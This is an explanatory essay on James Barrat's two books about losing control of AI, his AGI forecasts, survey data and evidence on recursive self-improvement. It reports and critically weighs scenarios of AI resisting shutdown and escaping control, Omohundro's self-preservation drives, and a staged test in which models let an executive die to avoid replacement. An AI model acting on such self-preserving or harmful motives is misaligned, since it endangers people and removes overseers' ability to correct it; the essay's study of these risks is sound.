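# James Barrat's The Intelligence Explosion (2025) and how his AI forecasts changed after 2013

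## Barrat, his two books and the argument they share

James Barrat, born in 1960, is an American documentary filmmaker and the author of two books about the danger that people will lose control of artificial intelligence (AI). Thomas Dunne Books published the first, *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, in October 2013. St. Martin's Press published the second, *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything*, on September 2, 2025. ChatGPT and its rivals reached the public between the two books. In both, Barrat expects engineers to build a machine as capable as a person and that machine to improve itself until nobody can control it.

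A few terms recur in both books. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. In the opening chapter of the 2013 book, Barrat wrote of "friendliness" instead. Generative AI, which the public hardly discussed in 2013, refers to systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code after training on large amounts of data.

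### From enthusiast to critic

Barrat studied philosophy and then spent decades making films for National Geographic, the BBC, Discovery and American public television, many of them on archaeology and religion. In 2000 he worked on a film about Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for which he interviewed the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looks forward to machines outgrowing human intelligence. According to Danaylov's *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (2013), meeting Clarke completely changed Barrat's view of AI. Clarke told him that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on Earth, and that anything more intelligent would steer it instead. Barrat was still repeating the remark in 2026.

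His own account makes the change look slower. In a May radio conversation, WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), he recalled starting a book in 2009 or 2010 as "kind of a celebration" of the internet as an emerging giant brain. That was about nine years after he met Clarke. He kept getting sidetracked by a habit he noticed among AI experts, who would lecture for 45 minutes or more and mention only in the last five that the technology might escape control or destroy humanity. He now calls this the "five minute problem", though the chapter in his 2013 book is titled "The Two-Minute Problem".

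Barrat told WXXI that he originated only some of the ideas in his books and owes much of the rest to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has worked on the risk of extinction from AI since about 2000. Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable AI reason to protect itself and gather resources, tendencies he called basic AI drives. Brundage (2015) classed Barrat's first book as journalism, in a field that otherwise consisted mostly of conference papers and edited volumes until the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.

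### Good's intelligence explosion

Both of Barrat's titles echo a passage by I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

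Barrat gave Good a chapter of the 2013 book, and the website io9 reprinted the chapter as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. In it, he complains that writers nearly always drop Good's condition that the machine be docile. They also drop the paper's opening sentence, where Good said humanity's survival depended on building the machine early. The habit has lasted, and jefftk (2026) reports in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* having only seen people cite the paper for a single paragraph.

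The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than Barrat says. He traces it to talks that Good gave around 1962, after IBM had asked him to assess the Perceptron, an early neural network. But Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) had already described a machine designing a better machine until an "explosion" follows. Good thought the result might be utopia or extermination, and his remedy was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, an approach now called alignment.

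Good ended up a pessimist. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for thirty years, gave Barrat a biographical note that Good had written for an award in 1998 and never read aloud. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. Barrat saw the note as a message in a bottle. It let him cite Good in support of his view, but its only new argument is the point about competition between nations.

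### The argument in four steps

"The Busy Child", the opening chapter of Barrat's 2013 book, tells the story of an AI of that name that rewrites its own program on a supercomputer its makers have unplugged from the internet. The four steps below all appear in that chapter. They appear again, in much the same order, in "How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence", Barrat's summary of his second book for the Next Big Idea Club.

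1. *AI reaches human level.* Barrat leans here on the Church–Turing hypothesis, which in his telling means that a computer can carry out anything a person can write down as a step-by-step procedure. If the brain's work amounts to such a procedure, a computer can do it too. The step assumes that nothing in human thought lies outside computation, and that people go on paying for the attempt. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a skeptic's talk, starts its own list of the premises with the plain fact that thinking minds exist.

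2. *The AI improves itself.* This is Good's deduction, and the name for the loop is recursive self-improvement. Each rewrite of the Busy Child takes minutes and adds 3 percent to its intelligence, with every gain building on the last. About 234 such rewrites multiply intelligence a thousandfold, and at twelve minutes apiece they fit into the two days that Barrat allows. The arithmetic depends on the last improvement being as easy to find as the first. Suppose instead that each gain is 1 percent smaller than the one before: 3 percent, then 2.97, then 2.94. The machine then levels off at just under twenty times its starting point, however long it runs.

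3. *It has goals or drives that nobody chose.* Barrat offers two routes. Omohundro's drives would arise as by-products of whatever goal the makers did choose. Or the makers word the goal badly: told to eliminate cancer, a machine might eliminate the people who can get it. Neither route requires malice, and Barrat's comparison is with farmers, who do not hate field mice and plow up their dens anyway. The assumption is that an advanced AI pursues its goals steadily and plans ahead for them, where a simpler system would answer a question and stop.

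4. *People cannot correct it.* A machine bent on its goal has reason to prevent anyone from rewriting the goal or cutting the power. Barrat's makers think of programming in friendliness only after the machine has overtaken them, when it can outplan its guards, and the guards "have to lose just once". He assumes that intelligence outweighs the advantages people would still hold, such as possession of the building and the plug. He assumes as well that nobody fixed the goals while that was still easy.

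A reader can accept that AI will rapidly improve itself and still doubt that it will develop these drives. Things could also turn out well if the machine is docile, which was Good's condition. Barrat's conclusion in 2013 was conditional too. He called extinction likely if people did not begin to prepare with great care.

Barrat calls it a fallacy to credit machines with human motives, but his story gets some of its persuasive force from doing so. In the same chapter, he asks readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice, and writes that the captive machine "wants its freedom". Omohundro's reasoning doesn't depend on this comparison, and readers who were persuaded mainly by the comparison have weaker grounds for accepting the third step than they may think.

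### What changed in the 2025 book

The contents page of *The Intelligence Explosion* (Barrat, 2025) shows how far Barrat had moved from the Busy Child. The book has thirteen chapters between its prologue and epilogue, and the early ones deal with AI that people already use. The first two are "What's the worst that could happen?" and "The worst gets worser". The next two are both called "Under the hood". One is subtitled "always look on the bright side of life", which suggests it covers AI's benefits, and the other "unreliable, unpredictable, and illegal". The fifth is "Generative AI on trial". Barrat doesn't reach Good's idea until the next three chapters, subtitled "lighting the fuse", "two roads to ignition" and "countdown". A chapter on the alignment problem follows, and the last four chapters include "Boom or bust?" and "How will you spend your money when you're dead?"

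*Our Final Invention* (2013) nearly reversed this order. It began with an imaginary superintelligence, then built up the theory behind it in chapters on Omohundro's drives, Good and a "hard takeoff". None of its chapter titles mentioned alignment, a word Barrat still uses loosely. When WXXI's host asked him what it means, he answered that people should not create something they then have to compete with for resources, which describes one result of failed alignment but doesn't define the term.

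Barrat's argument in 2013 was mainly about a hypothetical machine, but by 2025 he was drawing largely on machines that had been built. His summary of the second book has four main kinds of evidence, and they do not all support the same part of the argument.

Barrat's argument relies most on the opacity of AI systems. Developers can see what goes into a generative model and what comes out, but they cannot fully explain what happens in between. Barrat quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook: "We have absolutely no idea how it works". A dangerous system would be hard to correct if nobody could inspect its workings. Barrat had already made this point in his chapter on Good, where he called neural networks "black box" systems that nobody could ever verify as safe. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using such systems.

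Invented facts have a weaker link to Barrat's argument. Generative models sometimes produce confident falsehoods, which specialists call hallucinations. Barrat illustrates this with a chatbot-style answer he wrote himself, about a study of chocolate and memory by a "Dr. Leah Wolfe" of Stanford, who does not exist. Hallucination is a good reason not to trust a chatbot with important work, but it is weak evidence about drives. If anything, it counts against the idea that such systems are close to outwitting everyone.

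Barrat also points out that as models grew larger, they picked up skills such as translation and writing code without anyone programming them in. This does not establish his third step, because an unplanned skill differs from an unplanned goal. It does support the more modest claim that developers cannot reliably foresee what a larger model will be able to do.

The war in Gaza is the fourth case. Barrat writes that surveillance systems there are turning into weapons systems, and he discusses them alongside the surveillance of Uyghurs in western China. In its text for the audiobook of *The Intelligence Explosion*, the publisher goes further and says the Israeli military uses AI-enhanced surveillance "to facilitate genocide". In both accounts, people use the machines for goals that people chose, so the example fits Barrat's separate worry that whoever controls powerful AI will hold unprecedented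 power over everyone else.

The summary still uses the older method, including Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligence that turns all matter, including people, into paperclips because someone asked it for paperclips. Unlike the Busy Child, the newer evidence can be checked. For example, according to the audiobook text, only about 5 percent of US businesses used AI, because they were aware of its failings. A survey of businesses can confirm or refute that figure.

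### How to read his forecasts

Barrat seldom dates his forecasts, and the dates attributed to him often came from someone else. The clearest case is the claim that AI could match and then surpass human intelligence "in as little as a decade", which comes from the publisher's description of *Our Final Invention*. In the first chapter, Barrat wrote only that "some believe" developers would reach human level in a little more than a decade. His own estimate was "someday soon, perhaps within your lifetime". By 2026, WXXI was introducing him as the man who had warned that AI could surpass people within a decade. A speakers' agency page, Wolfman Productions' *Can we Survive Superintelligence?*, says his predictions are "reality today" and supports this with a five-year estimate that it credits to unnamed AI experts. Barrat's own summary of the 2025 book gives no date for AGI, although one of the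 book's chapters is called "countdown".

Barrat gives even fewer probabilities. In the WXXI conversation, the host supplied the percentages for extinction, quoting the heads of AI companies. Barrat prefers "could", "likely" and "I think", but without numbers it is hard to see how demanding a four-step argument is. A reader who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole sequence about 41 percent, which is alarming for the end of humanity but less than an even chance.

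Barrat's figures for how much more intelligent machines could become also need careful reading. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Intelligence Explosion* quotes him on a superintelligence "a million times more intelligent" than humans, and the Busy Child was a thousand times more intelligent after two days. Barrat defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems in a variety of novel environments, a definition he takes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The definition has no unit of measurement, so there is no way to distinguish a thousandfold gain from a millionfold one. Human-level intelligence is easier to test because people can do the same tasks as the machine and compare results.

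## When human-level AI would come, and who would build it

Barrat gave his most definite date for AGI, "about 2030", in a 2017 interview. His first book gave a range that works out to 2023 to 2033. Neither deadline has passed, and in May 2026 he told WXXI that AGI "hasn't been created yet". In the same conversation he admitted one clear mistake, which was about who would build it.

### The dates he has given

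The range comes from *Our Final Invention*, in which Barrat wrote of "the nascent AGI due out in the next decade or two". The book was published in October 2013, so the two decades end in October 2033. He began the sentence with "I think", so it is better evidence of his own view than the first chapter's remark about what "some believe". "Nascent" makes the forecast easier to meet, since an early and patchy form of general intelligence might count.

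The publisher's phrase, "in as little as a decade", gave only the near end of that range, making 2023 the earliest possible year without setting a latest one. The abstract of Barrat's 2014 talk, on Purdue University's *Dawn or Doom* page, was even less specific. It said machines would match and then surpass human intelligence "within the next few decades", which extends into the 2040s. Someone who followed Barrat at the time could have expected AGI in ten, twenty or thirty years.

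By 2017 he was willing to name a year. In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat*, he began by warning that "no one can get it right". Several years earlier, he went on, he had polled some AI developers, and their mean date was 2045. He himself now agreed with Ray Kurzweil on about 2030, and thought it "might be as early as 2025". (Kurzweil's own year is 2029, which the publisher's note in Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* traces to his earlier books.)

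Barrat chose an earlier date than the people he had polled because deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, seemed to him to be the technical breakthrough that AI needed. While he was writing his first book, the AI developer Ben Goertzel had told him that the field needed one. Barrat judged well, since deep learning produced the generative AI he wrote about in 2025. This was a reason to expect AGI sooner, but it didn't favor 2030 over 2027 or 2035. He relied on Kurzweil for the specific year.

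In the same interview, Barrat repeated his old phrase, saying that machines more intelligent than people would arrive "in the next decade or two", which by then meant 2027 to 2037. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, uses the term *moving horizon* for forecasters' tendency to put AGI some 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, though the finding rests on limited data. Barrat's forecasts only partly fit this pattern. The dates implied by his phrase moved forward with the calendar, but 2030 falls within the range he had given in 2013, so he had not postponed the event.

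His promoters have been less careful. Macmillan Speakers' *James Barrat*, which lists the 2025 book as forthcoming, still advertises a talk on machines that could eclipse human abilities "in as little as a decade". The decade is counted from whenever someone reads the claim, so its end moved from 2023 for a reader in 2013 to 2035 for a reader in 2025, and the forecast can never be proved wrong.

The second book seems to give no firmer date. In his summary of it, Barrat begins his description of the intelligence explosion with "If we ever reach AGI", which is more guarded than anything he said in 2017. Matt Kelland, who reviewed the book on Goodreads in June 2025, mentions predictions for 2026, 2028 and 2035, but not who made them or what they were about, so they can't be attributed to Barrat. Other readers on the site had very different impressions of the timing, which they probably wouldn't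 have had if the book had named a year. One understood him to believe that AI has nearly surpassed people, if it hasn't already. Another was reassured by the lack of a continuous line from today's language models to AGI. In an endorsement of the book, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested that AGI may be "years or even decades" away.

Barrat gave WXXI no year either, saying only that machines smarter than people were "getting close". On its web page, WXXI phrases his old forecast as a question about what would happen if AI surpassed people within a decade. That is closer to what he wrote than the station's introduction is.

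| Year | Words | Who said it | Date implied | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | "due out in the next decade or two" | Barrat, in his first book | 2023–2033 | Open |
| 2013 | "in as little as a decade" | His publisher | 2023 at the earliest | Compatible with any later year |
| 2014 | "within the next few decades" | Abstract of his Purdue talk | Roughly the 2040s at the latest | Open |
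| 2017 | "about 2030" | Barrat, agreeing with Kurzweil | 2030 | Open |
| 2017 | "might be as early as 2025" | Barrat | 2025 at the earliest | Passed without AGI, by his own account |
| 2017 | "the mean date was 2045" | Barrat, on developers he had polled | 2045 | Open |
| 2025 | "If we ever reach AGI" | Barrat, summarizing his second book | None | Cannot be scored |
| 2025 | "in as little as a decade" | His speakers' agency | 2035 at the earliest | Compatible with any later year |
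| 2026 | "hasn't been created yet" | Barrat, to WXXI | None | A statement about the present |

### The poll behind "2045"

The poll that Barrat mentioned in 2017 was almost certainly one that he and Goertzel ran after AGI-11, a 2011 conference for people working on AGI. According to *AGI-11 survey* (Mills 2018), they emailed two questions to participants in the conference, which had more than 200 registrations, and received sixty replies, a response rate of under 30 percent.

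The first question was when AGI would be "effectively implemented", and the choices were before 2030, 2030–2049, 2050–2099, after 2100, and never. Nearly half of the respondents chose "before 2030", and nearly 90 percent expected AGI before 2100. Respondents used their own definitions of AGI ("however I define it"), so people who gave the same answer may have had different machines in mind. The second question was whether AGI would be a net benefit to humankind. About 85 percent answered that it would, so few respondents shared Barrat's fear of AGI, although many agreed with him about when it would arrive.

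These shares allow a rough estimate of the median, the date by which half the respondents expected AGI. If "nearly half" means 45 percent and "nearly 90 percent" means 88 percent, then 43 percent of respondents expected AGI between 2030 and 2100, and the first 5 points of that group bring the total to half. Spreading the group's guesses evenly over the seventy years puts the median at 2030 + (5 ÷ 43) × 70, or about 2038. If the first share was 48 percent, the median is 2033 or 2034. Both estimates are probably a little late, because guesses after 2030 probably cluster in the earlier decades.

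A mean is harder to calculate from these answers because each answer first needs a year. If "before 2030" counts as 2020 and 2030 to 2099 counts as 2065, the mean is about 2042 without the people who answered "after 2100" or "never", and about 2049 if they all count as 2100. Barrat's 2045 is therefore a believable mean, but it depends heavily on how he treated the 12 percent who gave those last two answers. The 2045 figure also makes his move to 2030 look like a bolder break with the experts than it was, since nearly half of the people he polled had already expected AGI before 2030.

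The year 2045 also appears in an older poll. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes answers from 21 people who attended the same conference series in 2009. Their median dates for AI passing a Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation, were 2020 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for a 50 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the survey's median date for AI beyond the human level as 2045. Goertzel worked on both polls, and Barrat may have mixed them up, though nothing confirms it.

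Whichever poll he meant, people who go to a conference on AGI are unusually likely to think that AGI is coming. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds the median AGI researcher about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside that specialty. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap at about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and about sixty years between the least optimistic.

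Enthusiasm also affects who replies to a survey. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses a larger survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which 64 percent of the delegates to an AGI conference replied, compared with 31 percent of everyone invited. The delegates made up 72 of the 170 respondents and typically gave earlier dates than the others. Barrat and Goertzel polled only AGI conference delegates, most of whom did not reply.

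*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 answers collected at another conference, in January 2011. The median date for an even chance of human-level machines was 2050, about a decade later than the AGI-11 median. The different audience may explain some of that gap, although with samples this small, some of it could be chance. Specialists may also know more about their own subject than their colleagues do, as AI Impacts concedes. Even so, a poll like AGI-11's is better evidence of what AGI enthusiasts believed in 2011 than of when AGI will come.

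### Who would build it

When WXXI's host praised the first book's foresight, Barrat volunteered what he "got really wrong". He had not expected private companies to be the first to create AGI. He thought it would be the US government, probably the National Security Agency (NSA), because of what he remembered as the agency's $50 billion secret budget. (The figure is closer to the budget of all the US intelligence agencies together.)

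In November 2013, Barrat had named a wider range of possible builders than that. He told Science Book a Day that human-level AI was "job number one" for many corporations and government bodies, and named Google, IBM, the NSA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He singled out Google, which had hired Kurzweil to reverse-engineer the brain and create AGI, and called this project "the Manhattan Project of intelligent machines". He said more about the NSA's use of AI to search Americans' phone records and emails than about its role in building human-level AI. His 2026 confession therefore slightly overstates his error.

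He had also given a good argument for expecting companies to build human-level AI first. He said in 2013 that a human brain's intelligence at the price of a computer would be "the hottest commodity in the history of the world". If so, investors would fund it, and no secret budget would be needed. By 2017 he had largely dropped the idea of a government lead, nine years before he apologized for it. He told Mountain Beltway that the armed forces had "deep pockets", but that the best programmers had gone to Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Baidu and other firms. He still expected the military to build dangerous weapons and intelligent malware.

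The companies and methods Barrat named in 2013 have a mixed record. Google is among the leading developers today, but IBM is not. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so Barrat could not have named either in his first book, as he pointed out to WXXI. In 2013 he expected progress to come from machines modeled on the brain. He described IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as the first of a new kind of computer "designed from the ground up to work like a brain", and he also cited a billion-euro European brain project. Today's leading models are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, with little attempt to copy the brain's anatomy.

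Nobody has built AGI, so a government could still build it first, but it would have to overtake the companies that already have the strongest models.

### How the dates stand in December 2026

Whether 2030 looks early or late depends mostly on what counts as AGI. The least demanding test in these polls is the Turing test, which AI has arguably passed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at once. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. By that standard, Barrat's "as early as 2025" was right, and the AGI-09 respondents' median of 2040 was fifteen years too late. But a five-minute chat is an easy test, and Barrat doesn't accept that AGI has arrived.

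Completing work tasks is a harder test for AI than conversation. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, or more than three working days. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace held, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours around autumn 2028.

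This is the best evidence for Barrat's 2030 date, but it has two weaknesses. First, METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from problems whose answers can be checked, while AGI would also have to handle work in every other field. Second, an AI that completes a year-long project half the time has a failure rate that few employers would accept from a person.

Forecasters asked about a broader milestone give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming the milestone is reached this century.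 Both dates are well after 2033, the end of Barrat's range, but the milestone is also much more demanding than AGI. An AI that matched an average accountant, lawyer and chemist would count as human-level but fall short of the top tenth of each profession.

Small changes in a question's wording can move forecasts of human-level AI by decades. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The researchers gave a 10 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and an even chance by 2047. But when asked when machines could take over all occupations, they put the even chance at 2116. An occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks, so the two forecasts should be close together. They are 69 years apart, so at least one must be badly wrong. Barrat's critics and admirers can both cite the survey to support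 their views.

Such panels may be predicting dates that are too late, since the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before. Experts can also disagree widely about a single milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with million-dollar prizes, by 2040. Another quarter put the chance at 81 percent. A median doesn't show that spread, which is another reason not to treat 2047 or 2050 as a safe estimate.

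Barrat has not settled on one definition of human-level AI. In 2017 he described AGI as machines "roughly as intelligent as humans", which a system could satisfy while still failing at many things people do well. In his summary of the 2025 book, he describes AI that can perform "nearly any task a human can, in any field". He doesn't limit this to "intellectual" tasks, so taken literally it would include plumbing and surgery. Judging by METR's trend, "about 2030" has a fair chance of being right under the looser 2017 definition. The stricter 2025 definition also requires capable robots, and time horizons on software tasks cannot show that those will be ready in four years.

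## How fast AI would run ahead, and whether people would survive

Since 2013, Barrat has come to expect AI to pull ahead of people more slowly, but he has grown more pessimistic about what would happen to them. In two days, the Busy Child became a thousand times more intelligent than any human. In May 2026, Barrat told WXXI that once a machine matched a person, its intelligence would double every few days or months "from now until the end of time", and would soon be a million times ours.

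### Twenty doublings

A thousandfold gain in intelligence takes about ten doublings, and a millionfold gain takes about twenty. The Busy Child made a thousandfold gain in about two days, so its intelligence doubled roughly every five hours and would have reached a millionfold gain in four days. Barrat's 2026 wording is much looser. A millionfold gain takes two months if a machine's intelligence doubles every three days, twenty months if it doubles every month, and five years if it doubles every three months.

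The figure of a million dates back at least to Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, where Barrat, interviewed about his first book, spoke of machines "thousands or millions of times more intelligent than we are". His summary of the second book gives neither a multiple nor a rate. He writes only that if people ever reach AGI, "things could escalate quickly".

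Nobody can check these multiples, because intelligence has no agreed unit. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Engineers can measure the computing power used to train a model, but a millionfold increase in that is not the same as a millionfold increase in intelligence. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 100,000 to a million times as much effective computing power (raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as GPT-2, released about four years earlier. GPT-2 wrote grammatical nonsense, and GPT-4 could answer hard questions about law and science. That was a very large change, but few people would call it a millionfold gain in intelligence.

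Shane Legg, whose definition of intelligence Barrat uses, and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a report in June 2026 on the path from AGI to superintelligence. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news article, they set the threshold for superintelligence at what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years, rather than at a multiple of human intelligence. Someone could in principle test a machine against that standard.

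The table compares Barrat's doublings with two quantities that researchers have measured or estimated. Neither quantity measures intelligence, and both trends could speed up or slow down.

| What doubles | Time per doubling | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The Busy Child's intelligence, 2013 | About 5 hours | About 4 days |
| Machine intelligence in Barrat's 2026 forecast, at one doubling a month | 1 month | 20 months |
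| Length of software task that AI completes half the time, from METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 6 years |
| Effective training compute over the next decade, as projected in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | About 5 months | Nearly 9 years |

### What could slow the loop

Barrat explained exponential growth to WXXI with the example of water lilies that double every few days. The lilies stop doubling once they cover the pond, and self-improving AI may also reach a limit, such as the available computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they run short of electricity, and that chip production and a shortage of data could also limit them.

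Experiments also limit the speed of AI progress, because a machine that thinks of a better design must still train a model to test it, and training takes time however clever the designer is. The delay is worse in fields such as drug development, where someone has to wait for cells or patients to respond. The paper still forecasts that AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. That is a strong claim, but the explosion it describes is far slower than Barrat's.

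These limits might not keep people safe, because superintelligence may not require individually brilliant machines. According to 新智元, the DeepMind report describes a scenario in which a thousand human-level AIs multiply tenfold each year. After five years there would be 100 million, sharing what they learn and thinking perhaps a hundred times faster than people. The report also lists six possible obstacles.

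### Evidence from inside the AI companies

By late 2026, researchers could look for signs of the loop at AI companies, but Google DeepMind's statements seem to conflict. In October, the lab reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, whereas Barrat's loop involves no scientists.

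Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that develops its own successor without help. Its article *When AI builds itself* states that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. It also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

More code does not necessarily mean faster progress. METR, the group behind the time-horizon figures, spent eleven weeks trying to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. An eightfold increase in code thus accompanied perhaps a doubling in the pace of progress. The two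 figures have different baselines, but the gap suggests that writing code was not the main constraint.

The estimate of double the pace is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the work.

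How fast AI progresses from here depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If the pace doubles once and stays there, each year's worth of progress takes six months. If the pace doubles again after each year's worth of progress, the first takes six months, the next three, the next one and a half, and the endless series adds up to only one year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation of this kind implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to begin in 2027, according to jefftk.

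Barrat has better support for his feedback loop than he had in 2013, when he could only imagine one. METR has evidence of one increase in pace at one company, with people still doing part of the work. Nobody has observed anything like a monthly doubling of intelligence, which would require the acceleration to compound over many steps.

### Omohundro's drives

A very fast machine would threaten people only if it had a reason to harm them. Barrat takes that reason from Omohundro, but in 2026 he overstated how well established it is when he told WXXI that Omohundro had "proved mathematically" that AI will covet resources and will not want to be turned off.

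Omohundro's 2008 paper argues, but does not prove, that a system that has a goal and chooses whatever action best serves it gains by wasting less, staying switched on, acquiring resources and finding new methods. In his first book, Barrat calls these the drives for efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, he explains that the machine "backs into these drives" because it would otherwise keep running into problems it could have predicted.

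Suppose a robot's only goal is to win chess games. It expects to win a hundred more if it stays on and none if someone switches it off, so it gains from any method of staying on that sacrifices fewer than a hundred wins. The mathematics is sound and comes from economists' theory of rational choice. But the result depends on the goal. If wins after an order to stop count for nothing, the robot has no reason to resist the order. Omohundro's claim about the chess robot begins "Without special precautions", a condition that Barrat kept in 2013 and dropped on the air.

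Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved a related theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They showed that in certain simplified environments, most goals make it optimal to keep one's options open, which usually includes not being shut down. The theorem covers agents that choose perfectly, and it takes experiments to find out whether training produces anything close to such an agent.

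Barrat believes experiments have settled the question. He told WXXI that in one, an AI arranged for "its maker to be gassed", in a place without oxygen, because the man planned to unplug it. He didn't name the study, but he almost certainly meant *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. In its most extreme scenario, an executive who intends to replace an AI system is trapped in a server room where the oxygen is running out. The AI can cancel the automatic call for help, and most of the models Anthropic tested did so at least some of the time. The executive was fictional and wasn't the AI's maker, and the AI hadn't put him in the room.

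A staged test like this can show that a model can choose a harmful act and that its training hasn't reliably prevented it from doing so. This is serious because companies train their models to refuse to hurt people. But the researchers wrote the threat, the motive and the opportunity into the story and left the model few other options. The results therefore can't show how often a model would do the same in ordinary use, or whether it was protecting itself or continuing a story whose ending seemed obvious. Omohundro's drives are supposed to persist across situations, so better evidence would be the same behavior in many settings that nobody had designed to provoke it.

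Even proof that AI would try to preserve itself would not establish that it will kill everyone. The machine would also have to calculate that killing people is safer or takes fewer resources than hiding from them, bargaining with them or making itself useful. Barrat fills this gap in his first book by supposing that a machine with resources to spare would eliminate threats that might not appear for a thousand years. In his 2025 summary, he instead writes that AI "might develop strange new motivations" its creators never imagined. Omohundro tries to deduce an AI's motives in advance, which nobody could do if they were that strange.

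### The odds of survival

In 2013 Barrat usually attached a condition to his warnings. He said extinction was likely if people failed to prepare, and he told Smithsonian magazine that AI would be catastrophic if "unregulated". But at the end of his chapter on Good, he wrote, without any condition, that both men believed the intelligence explosion "wouldn't end well".

By 2025 Barrat mainly gave the gloomier version of his forecast. He wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion* that he doesn't "think we're going to make it" and that there is "some hope in these pages but not much". His summary of the book ends more mildly, with a call for oversight, regulation and transparency "if we want to stay in control". In May 2026 he told WXXI that it was "practically too late" and that he felt bad for his children. He also said he had stopped trying to be measured because nobody with the power to change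 course was doing anything.

If that explanation is right, he could have become gloomier without changing his mind about the machines. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction is 70 percent if people don't prepare and 10 percent if they do. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that people will prepare should put the overall risk at 40 percent. If that person later lowers the chance of preparation to 10 percent, the overall risk rises to 64 percent, which is enough to move them from "we'll probably survive" to "I don't think we're going to make it".

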